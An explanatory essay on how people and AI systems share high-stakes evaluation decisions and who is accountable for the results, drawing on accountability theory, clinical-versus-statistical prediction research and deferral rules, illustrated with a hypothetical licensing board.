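# Human and AI judgement in high-stakes evaluation: decision quality and institutional accountability

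## What high-stakes evaluation is and what accountability requires

High-stakes evaluation means judging a person, their work or their condition when the result decides something important for them, such as a job, a licence, a treatment or their liberty. Employers, universities, courts, hospitals and public agencies have long relied on people to make these judgements, and have built appeals, second opinions and professional discipline to check them. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned from data to score, rank, summarise or recommend. They therefore have to decide how people and software should share the judgement and who is accountable for the result.

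Four hypothetical but ordinary cases show the range of high-stakes evaluation. An employer gets several hundred applications for one post, and a ranking program picks the twenty that a recruiter will read. A journal asks a scientist to review a manuscript, and she has a language model (software that generates text) draft her objections. A hospital screens healthy women for breast cancer, and software marks suspicious regions on each mammogram before a radiologist decides whom to call back. A benefits agency scores claims for risk of fraud, and a caseworker refuses those with the highest scores.

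In each of these, an institution, meaning the body in whose name someone decides, has authority over a person who cannot easily go elsewhere. The claimant has no rival agency to try, and the researcher who submits a manuscript does not choose the reviewer. People can also dispute the criteria, such as what makes a candidate promising or a contribution novel. Even with a mammogram, where the tumour is either there or not, how much suspicion justifies a recall is a choice that doctors can dispute. Errors in either direction do harm (a missed cancer, a needless biopsy), and most of it falls on the person judged. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, count medical diagnosis, the allocation of services and educational assessment among the high-stakes decisions of the public sector, and note that mistakes there can harm groups as well as individuals. A flawed ranking program,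 for example, repeats its flaw in every shortlist it produces.

### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" is used so widely in speeches and policy documents that it often means little more than good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it narrowly so that he could check whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone. He described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

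Each part of the definition rules something out, which is easiest to see with a refused benefit claim.

- **The actor** can be a person or an organisation, so here either the caseworker or the agency.
- **The forum** is somebody in particular: an appeal tribunal, an ombudsman, a parliamentary committee, a superior, even a journalist. A leaflet addressed to the world at large has no forum.
- **The duty** may come from statute or from mere expectation, but the actor has to feel bound by it. An agency that explains itself only when it likes is not accountable.
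- **Explaining and justifying** takes more than information. "The system gave this claim a high score" reports what happened and offers no reason why refusal was right.
- **Questioning** lets the tribunal test the account: what went into the score, and whether the caseworker looked at anything else.
- **Judgement** means that the tribunal can find the refusal wrong.
- **Consequences** run from fines and dismissal to a reversed decision or a ruined reputation.

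Bovens argued that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from handing over information. Some scholars disagree and think that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens avoided the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen get people redress without any power to punish, and because a forum may also reward. Another body can impose the consequence, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

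Many AI policy measures described as accountability fail this test. Publishing a model's documentation makes an agency transparent, which Bovens regards as a precondition for accountability, but does not by itself bring scrutiny by a specific forum. Requiring caseworkers to check every score before acting on it is control, exercised in advance. Neither measure obliges anyone to justify the refusal of a particular claim to a forum. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that exists or does not. An agency whose conscientious caseworkers give it the virtue may still lack the mechanism.

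An actor is usually accountable to several forums. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and calls the difficulty of answering to them all the problem of many eyes, because each requires different information and applies different standards. A hospital that misses a tumour may have to satisfy a court about legality, a medical regulator about professional conduct and an inspectorate about procedure, and a record good enough for one may be useless to another.

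### Cause, blame, liability and the duty to answer

Suppose the tumour was visible on the mammogram, the software did not mark it, and the radiologist passed the scan as clear. The radiologist, the engineers who set the software's threshold, and the manager who cut the time for each reading all helped to cause the miss. By the standard test that Thompson (2017) sets out in *Designing Responsibility*, a person is causally responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened but for what they did or failed to do. Someone who meets this test is one causal factor among many, but not necessarily the main cause or guilty of the whole.

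Moral blame also requires fault. For Thompson, this means that the person acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion, and he reads both excuses strictly. Ignorance does not excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Executives can be at fault for a subordinate's mistake that they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The manager who allowed a minute per scan could therefore hardly be excused because nobody predicted this particular miss. Compulsion does not excuse someone whose choices were merely all unpleasant, which is usually what "I had no choice" means.

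Legal liability concerns who must compensate others or face a penalty. People often confuse it with responsibility in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, and then overlook answerability, the obligation to give an account. Statutes may also have their own tests of whether a human actually made the decision.

Accountability overlaps with all of these but is not the same as any of them. Someone who caused harm through a fault should nearly always have to answer for it, but a person or body can also have to answer without being at fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a community may designate a person or body to answer because of its rank, its money or its ability to explain, whether or not it directly caused the harm. The hospital can owe the patient an explanation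 before anyone knows whether there was a fault, and giving the explanation is often how people find out.

Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use to decide who must answer to it, such as the radiologist or the hospital. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do because they then don't have to search for the individuals responsible. It can call the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for all, which is quick but mostly unjust. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, as a medical disciplinary tribunal does. These strategies can coexist. Morgan and colleagues note that every patient admitted in the National Health Service of England and Wales has a named responsible consultant, yet the other professionals on the team may keep liability for their own areas.

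Thompson argues that if only individuals are held accountable, some will suffer for outcomes they could not have prevented. The last person to handle an AI-assisted file is especially at risk of becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. Holding only the organisation accountable treats its careful and careless members alike, which gives them little reason to be careful.

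A name on a form is not enough for accountability either. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) compares two peer reviewers. One forms her own view of a paper and uses AI to polish the wording. The other submits objections that a model wrote and that he could not evaluate or defend. Both are formally responsible for their reviews, but only the first owns hers. Judgement ownership means that a named person understands a judgement, endorses it, can defend it under challenge and is responsible for correcting it. Without such a person, the journal can still punish somebody for a bad review, but nobody can tell the manuscript's author why the reviewer raised an objection.

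### Many hands, and what computers add

Dennis Thompson observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to government decisions that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual remedies were to blame the person at the top or everybody, and he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each official caused and could have done differently.

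That approach also applies to the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large office this is often true, since any caseworker on the shift might have approved the same refusal. But Thompson notes that if it excuses one caseworker it excuses them all, and then nobody is responsible for the refusal, although one of them approved it. He concedes that even after a forum has given everyone their proper share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. He therefore proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation works and to fix or report its defects, so that someone can be held responsible for the next failure. They need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admits that each makes the other harder to achieve.

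Computers make the search even harder, as the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996, when she named four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited her argument for machine learning.

The first barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that look like faulty code. The second is "bugs", which programmers present as a natural hazard of the trade, so errors that may be due to negligence seem unavoidable. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have found one explanation for a harm, they tend to stop looking for the humans behind it, although a computer can no more bear moral blame than the bullet in a shooting can.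 The fourth is ownership without liability, as software companies keep the rights to their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage.

Machine learning has strengthened most of these barriers. The employer's shortlist may now depend on one firm that trained a general-purpose model, another that adapted it for recruitment, and a personnel department that chose the settings, each with some grounds for blaming another. The barrier of bugs has also changed. A programmer who called an error inevitable in 1996 may have been evading responsibility, but an engineer who says the same of a statistical model has a better case, because such models make errors even when everyone has built them well. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed cancer as one of the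 expected 6%.

It may be true that nobody was at fault for the individual miss, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough to use on patients. A forum can ask who made that decision, when and why. Cooper and colleagues themselves say that the barriers come from how companies build and sell software and how institutions adopt it, and need not be a permanent feature of the technology.

### Measuring how well people and AI decide together

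Accountability says nothing about whether the decisions were any good. For that, researchers compare three performances on the same task: the person alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the two together (J). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, use two comparisons:

- **Augmentation**: J > H. People with AI perform better than people alone.
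- **Synergy**: J > max(H, A). People with AI perform better than the stronger of the two working alone.

The meta-analysis pools experiments that used different scales, so it expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their typical spread, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

Augmentation and synergy are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes AI assistance look better than it is. Suppose radiologists alone read 80 scans in 100 correctly, the software alone reads 90, and radiologists using the software read 85 (the numbers are invented). This is augmentation, because the radiologists do better with the software than without it, but it is not synergy, because the software does better still on its own. On accuracy alone, the hospital would have done better to leave the radiologists out.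 The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), noted that many studies measure only augmentation, while most people who talk about the promise of human-AI systems mean synergy.

Averages also hide how the errors arise. For a single yes-or-no decision on which the AI gives advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
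|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Right decision | Underreliance: wrong decision |
| **AI wrong** | Overreliance: wrong decision | Right decision, AI error caught |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will usually decide correctly without having shown this ability. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. A caseworker may distrust a fraud score but follow it anyway because the queue is long. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 tested novices, so evidence is limited on how practising professionals behave.

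The table ignores what the person would have decided unaided. If a radiologist had already wrongly judged a scan clear and the software then agreed, the table records overreliance, though the software may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter scheme in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice. It counts overreliance only when someone whose first answer was right switches after seeing wrong advice. When the first answer and the advice agree, it draws no conclusion about reliance. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, keeps both counts, one for agreeing with a wrong AI and one for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The second is better evidence that the AI caused the error, but an institution can collect it only if reviewers take the time to write down their own view first.

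### A licensing board with 1,000 applications

A hypothetical licensing board receives 1,000 applications to practise a profession and must grant or refuse each one. It employs human reviewers and has an AI system that can read the files and recommend a decision. Granting a licence to an unfit applicant puts the public at risk, and refusing a fit one takes away a livelihood. An independent team later audits all 1,000 files in full, including the refusals, and establishes the right decision for each.

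Real boards almost never get such an audit. Refused applicants do not go on to practise, so nobody learns how they would have done, and experts may disagree about what fitness means. The audit is there so that we can count how often the AI was right, how often the reviewers were right, and which of them prevailed when they differed. It does not determine who owes a wrongly refused applicant an explanation, and the board has to settle that before it receives the first file.

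There are four main views of how the board should proceed. In the first, a person decides every case and the AI only advises. In the second, the board lets the AI decide some cases and sends the rest to people. In the third, the board divides the work within each case, so the AI might check documents and dates while a person judges character and competence. In the fourth, the institution answers for the whole system, including the choice of software, the reviewers' workload and the route for appeals. The fourth view does not specify who decides, so the board could combine it with any of the other three.

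## The case for a person deciding every case with AI as adviser

Under this arrangement, the licensing board's AI system reads each application and produces a score or a recommendation, perhaps with draft reasons. A reviewer reads the file, weighs the AI's output, and makes and signs the decision. She can overrule the AI whenever she thinks it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, describes this as the dominant way of using algorithms in consequential decisions. The usual justification is that the expert will correct the algorithm's mistakes before they affect anyone.

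*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a version of this arrangement that Nevada's employment department planned for contested unemployment claims. A language model processes the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. A human referee reviews the draft and, if they agree with it, signs and issues it. Otherwise the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The department expected the time for each ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

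A stricter version bars AI from some judgements. The board might let software check for missing documents but forbid any score for an applicant's character, because a reviewer who has seen a score may struggle to form her own view. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) points to a possible basis for such a ban in American criminal law. Defendants have so far used the constitutional right to a jury mainly to stop judges from deciding facts reserved for the jury. Huq sees no conceptual reason why they could not also use it to keep some algorithmic inputs out of sentencing.

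The argument for having a person decide every case has four premises:

1. An institution that judges someone owes them reasons.
2. Only a person can hold those reasons, revise them when someone objects, and suffer consequences for them.
3. People see facts that the model lacks.
4. Authority that the law gives to an office-holder may not pass to software.

Experiments can test the claim about facts. The other three concern what institutions owe people, and a more accurate model would not refute them.

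### Reasons and the people who give them

Pasquale, who holds this view, worries that a claimant refused because of a probabilistic score may be unable to follow how the agreed facts led to the refusal. He allows exceptions for cases that are both simple and low-stakes, but he thinks these are rare, and by definition they exclude high-stakes evaluation. For example, a description of the event is enough explanation when a camera has filmed a car passing a red light, and software can issue a fishing licence if the applicant can appeal to a person within a reasonable time.

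Language models complicate the demand for reasons because they can write the reasons themselves. Nevada's referee would receive a plausible rationale with every recommendation, so a claimant could get a well-written explanation even if no official had thought about the claim. Pasquale therefore wants both stated reasons and a person who has reasoned through the case. He rejects the comparison with a law clerk, who also drafts rulings for someone else to sign. A clerk draws on her experience of the world when she applies legal reasoning, whereas a model predicts the next word and has no experience of what a refusal would do to the claimant.

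The case for a human decider seems weakest when it rests on how the written reasons were produced. A text's origin does not settle whether its reasons are good, and a referee can check a model's draft much as he would check a clerk's. A stronger argument is that somebody has to answer for the judgement once it is made. If a refused applicant objects that the board misread an old conviction, a model can generate a revised text, but it has no post, licence or reputation to lose if the misreading was careless.

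However, organisations can also answer for decisions and bear the consequences of mistakes. Accountability requires that some person or body be able to defend each refusal, but it does not follow that a person must make each one.

### Authority that an office-holder cannot hand over

The premise about authority fills part of that gap, at least for public offices. Pasquale takes it from an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister to consider representations from the public, including some from First Nations women who would not publicly disclose why the land was sacred to them, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister who must "consider" material has to apply his own mind to it. Assistants may help him learn the facts and arguments, but he cannot simply adopt their view of how much weight these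 deserve. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations.

Because the ruling bars even an excellent clerk from doing the minister's weighing for him, it does not matter whether a model is as good as a clerk. The ruling also casts doubt on the seemingly harmless practice of having a board's reviewers read only AI summaries of applications. The board would be close to the minister's position even if the software recommended nothing.

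In a later immigration case the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale concedes that requiring the minister to read every page would be too much. He thinks the minister should personally consider the central arguments and the points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the state needs more ministers, or parliament must spread the duty among more officials.

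The premise covers only people to whom the law assigns a decision, such as a minister, and not a private employer's recruiter. The doctrine also varies by country. In Britain and Australia, people may be able to challenge an official who relied on technology without exercising his own discretion, but American law has no equivalent doctrine and focuses on whether the agency gave a satisfactory explanation.

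Enforcement is harder still, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer thought about the case. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping but had doubts about them. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and prove it, audits cost money, and the people with the power to impose them often don't want them. The signature also has legal effects. Experts warned that a Nevada court could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so if a careless referee signed off on an AI error, the court could not correct it.

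### Testing whether people see what the model lacks

Comparing the accuracy of experts and algorithms does not test the claim about facts, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose an outcome depends equally on something in the record and something outside it. An algorithm that uses the record precisely can be more accurate than an expert who uses both imprecisely, even though the expert knows something that no algorithm could learn from the record.

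They therefore look at cases with the same record. Write *X* for the recorded facts, *Y* for the true outcome and *Ŷ* for the expert's judgement. If experts add nothing to the record, then

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that once we know the recorded facts, the expert's judgement tells us nothing more about the outcome.

To see how the test works at the licensing board, suppose two applicants have identical records. The board's reviewer licenses one and refuses the other, and the audit later finds the first fit and the second unfit. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. One such pair proves little, since a reviewer who chose by coin toss would be right half the time. But suppose there are ten pairs in which both the decisions and the audit's findings differed, and the board's reviewer was right in nine. A reviewer who was guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the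 time (11 in 1,024), so this is good evidence that the board's reviewer used something outside the record. Alur and colleagues apply the same logic by computer, randomly swapping decisions within pairs many times and counting how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

The researchers tried it on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physician had to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula that turns nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a decision to send a patient home as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

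Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because the physicians had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The physicians clearly knew something outside the score, possibly whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the nine facts.

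The same physicians were much less impressive on plain accuracy:

| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients correctly sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
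| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Private knowledge in a few dozen pairs may not improve decisions much overall. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups, within which no small decision tree could usefully distinguish patients by risk. The physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within the groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 held-out patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance.

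A study of chest X-rays gives a different reason for caution. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 images. Neither side was reliably better overall. All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the images. Among these, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who had no collapse, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. Like the algorithms, the radiologists saw only the image, so they must have read it differently. A better algorithm might learn to read it that way too. The "true" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistakes common to the profession would count in the radiologists' favour.

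Outside medicine, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to academic advisers at Georgia State University, who used an early-warning system to find struggling students. The advisers logged 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or referring a student for career counselling. For five of these, the recorded data could not explain which students received the help, and the unexplained pattern was correlated with how the students later fared. Advisers mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances in their notes, which the system could not access. However, Schechtman and colleagues prove that such records alone cannot establish expertise. When a student's grades improve, the adviser may have chosen the right help, or may have offered it to a student who was going to improve anyway.

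The claim about facts has real support, but it depends on what a particular record contains. If the hospital adds a box for blood thinners to its form, some of the physicians' advantage may disappear. The finding therefore supports having people gather facts, which is a weaker conclusion than having them decide. In principle, even a little private knowledge is worth using. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a person who weighed her own evidence and the AI's perfectly would be more accurate than she or the AI would be alone, unless the AI's evidence already contained hers. In practice, people weigh the two much less well.

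### Simple formulas and inconsistent judges

The main objection to leaving the decision with a person predates modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about someone into a forecast. Grove and Meehl later defined both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The clinical method includes an admissions tutor's judgement as well as a doctor's, and both methods can use the same interviews, test results and life history.

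Mechanical prediction usually does at least as well as expert judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) records a count in which the clinician did better in at most 5% of 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies in mental health, also favoured statistical prediction, but only somewhat.

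These margins are modest, and in more than half of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, the formula was not substantially better than the expert. But even a tie counts against having an expert decide, because a formula costs far less per case. Many of the formulas that outperformed the experts were also very simple.

The experts do poorly partly because they disagree with one another and with themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). An insurance company asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The book also reports an older study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random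 differed by 3.8 years on average. Irrelevant events also affect decisions. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost.

Noise also undermines the argument from reasons. If two applicants with the same merits get different answers because they were assigned different reviewers, the board cannot give the refused applicant a reason that justifies the difference. Few institutions know how often this happens. Liming Zhu, in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, says one obstacle to judging an AI evaluator of grants, tenders and papers is that the existing human process has not been evaluated.

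Noise and expertise look identical in the record, since both mean that people with the same recorded facts get different decisions. The swap test tells them apart by checking the outcomes, and it can find expertise even where a formula is better overall. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes this precise. What it calls Meehl's postulate holds when the algorithm is better than the person both at detecting a condition and at ruling it out. It also defines "broken leg" cases, in which the person is right and the algorithm is wrong. The name comes from Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but has no record that he has just broken his leg. Such cases can exist even when the postulate holds. A reviewer who overrides the formula only in those cases improves on it, but one who thinks a third of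 files are such cases, and overrides the formula in all of them, probably makes the decisions worse.

### Huq against a general right to a human decision

Huq examined whether people have a legal or moral right to be judged by a person, even if formulas often do better. European law already gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

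Huq takes the worry behind such rules seriously. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. He then considers four grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and being given reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned or individualized enough, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

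He also doubts that human and machine decisions are as distinct as such a right assumes, because people are involved in both. The timing of their involvement is what matters in his account. For high-volume decisions with enough past data, such as welfare, hiring and bail, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court when they have complaints about due process, privacy or discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a preference for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

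Huq's example of Flint, Michigan, shows that insisting on human judgement can make decisions worse. Flint had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, and its hit rate fell sharply. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the grounds on which lawmakers have recognised new human rights in the past. Human decision-making had some of that support in Flint, despite the worse results.

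More recently, Adam-Prassl (2026) concluded more harshly in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the European right to a human decision has failed on every ground offered for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He still wants the law to protect human agency, but by doing more than putting a person in the loop.

These criticisms weaken the claim of a universal right to a human decision more than they weaken the case for having people decide every case. A board may have good reasons for that arrangement even if applicants have no right to demand it. *Tickner* concerned a duty that one statute gave to one minister, and that duty does not depend on a general theory.

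### What accuracy on a fixed target leaves out

Defenders of human decisions can also reply that comparisons between experts and formulas don't measure everything that matters in a decision. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines should replace human decision-makers because human judgement is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

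Admitting only the bleeding patients with scores above 7 gives the highest accuracy, 79%, but it sends home 27% of those who need admission. Clinical guidelines call for an algorithmic rule to catch at least 99% of them. Only one of the score rules in the table does that, and it sends home slightly fewer of the patients who don't need admission than the physicians do. Whether the formula is better than the physicians therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily, which accuracy figures can't determine.

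In licensing, the target is open to dispute. The board has to judge fitness, but a formula has to predict something on record, perhaps later complaints from clients. An applicant may argue that complaints are a poor measure of fitness, or that a conviction at nineteen should no longer count at forty, and somebody must be able to accept that argument. A formula can also be arbitrary even if it treats everyone alike. In the admissions experiment, "algorithmic sensitivity" means the extent to which arbitrary choices in building a model affect people's decisions. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on which version of the model the college installed.

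The reply is persuasive, but not enough to excuse noise. If a reviewer thinks an old conviction should not count, she can say so, and her colleagues should then apply the same rule to everyone else. The reply also does not settle when a person should become involved. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, and a person could hear such a challenge after software had made the first decision.

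The case for human decision remains good where the criteria are open to argument, where important facts are missing from the record, or where the law has named the decision-maker, but only if reviewers have time to think. A Nevada ruling used to take three hours. At that rate, the board's 1,000 applications would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time reviewer. At five minutes each, they would take about 83 hours, but hardly anyone could do in five minutes what Justice Burchett required of the minister. A board without 3,000 hours of reviewer time has to decide which applications a person will read carefully.

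## The case for dividing cases between AI and people

Supporters of deferral would make that choice by rule, with the AI settling the clear cases and people deciding the rest. Suppose the board can pay for 900 hours of reading. That is 54 minutes per application if people read all 1,000. If the AI settles 700 of them, reviewers have three hours for each of the other 300.

Dividing cases between AI and people makes sense only if the AI does better on some cases, people do better on others, and the board can tell in advance which are which. The AI doesn't have to be better overall. A typical applicant may have a standard degree and a clean record, and a reviewer who reads such files all day may add little except noise. An applicant with an old conviction, or a diploma from a college that no longer exists, needs someone who will phone and ask about it. Leaving the obvious cases to the AI would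 give reviewers more time for the hard ones.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reached a similar conclusion about radiologists in a 2023 working paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and overlooked how much those predictions overlapped with their own information. The economists concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

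### Deferral step by step

A deferral rule has five steps.

1. **Estimate confidence.** For each file, the AI produces a recommendation and a number for how likely it is to be right. With a language model, engineers can ask for that number directly, read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" or "false", or put the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree.
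2. **Calibrate it.** The raw numbers are often too high or too low. Confidence is calibrated if the AI is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90%. The board can take old files for which it knows the right decision, group them by raw score, and replace each score with the share of the group that the AI got right.
3. **Set a threshold.** The board chooses how much confidence it requires before the AI may settle a case.
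4. **Route.** Cases above the threshold get the AI's decision, and the others go to a reviewer.
5. **Monitor.** The board keeps checking that the confidence figures and the reviewers' accuracy are still what it assumed.

The threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Write *c* for the calibrated chance that the AI is right, *h* for the chance that a reviewer would be right, *L* for the harm of a wrong decision and *k* for the cost of a review. Sending the case to a person is worthwhile when

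(1 − *c*)*L* > (1 − *h*)*L* + *k*, or equivalently *c* < *h* − *k*/*L*.

If reviewers are right 80% of the time and a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, the threshold is 75%.

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose the board thinks that licensing an unfit applicant is five times as bad as refusing a fit one. At the same chance of error, an automatic grant then has five times the expected harm of an automatic refusal, so the board should demand more confidence before granting a licence automatically than before refusing one.

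The division of cases also depends on staffing. If reviewers can read only 300 files, the board has to pick the 300 where a review is likely to help most, whatever the formula recommends for the others. When a reviewer leaves and isn't replaced, the threshold falls and the AI decides cases that a person would have read a month earlier.

Monitoring is necessary because both the applicants and the software change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. If a hospital sends every mammogram scored 10 for extra reading, installing the update would therefore change which mammograms get it. The licensing board also will not learn whether the AI's decisions were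 right unless somebody reads a sample of the files the AI settled.

### What routing gains on 1,000 applications

Suppose the licensing board has 1,000 cases, 700 of them clear. The AI is right on 97% of the clear cases and 70% of the others. Reviewers are right on 87% of the clear cases and 80% of the others.

| Who decides | 700 clear cases | 300 other cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% | 70% | 88.9% |
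| People alone | 87% | 80% | 84.9% |
| AI on clear cases, people on the others | 97% | 80% | 91.9% |

Routing cases between the AI and people leads to 679 correct decisions on the clear cases and 240 on the others, or 919 in all. This is synergy, because the total is 70 more than people alone get right and 30 more than the AI alone, even though reviewers read fewer than a third of the files.

All of the gain comes from knowing which cases are clear. If the AI's confidence carried no information, the board would in effect be sending 300 random files to the reviewers. They would be right on 84.9% of those, and the AI would be right on 88.9% of the remaining 700. Overall accuracy would be 87.7%, lower than the 88.9% the AI would reach without the reviewers.

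*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that no rule for combining predictions is reliable in every setting unless it in effect always follows the same predictor. One predictor being very confident is not enough to overcome this limit. The theorem does allow a modest arrangement in which one party steps in only where the answer is obvious. Collaboration can also succeed when the designer knows more about the setting, so the board needs evidence of how well the AI and the board's reviewers have done on each kind of file.

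A fixed threshold uses only half of that evidence, because it depends on the AI's confidence and not on how well the reviewer would do. A system trained to defer learns from past files that include both the reviewers' decisions and the right answers, and it sends a case to a person only where people tend to do better. Suppose 100 of the 300 unclear applications involve foreign diplomas, on which the AI is right 72% of the time and reviewers only 66%. The fixed threshold of 75% sends them all to reviewers. A system trained to defer would keep them, and the board's total would rise to 92.5%. However, the board would have to retrain the system when the reviewers change.

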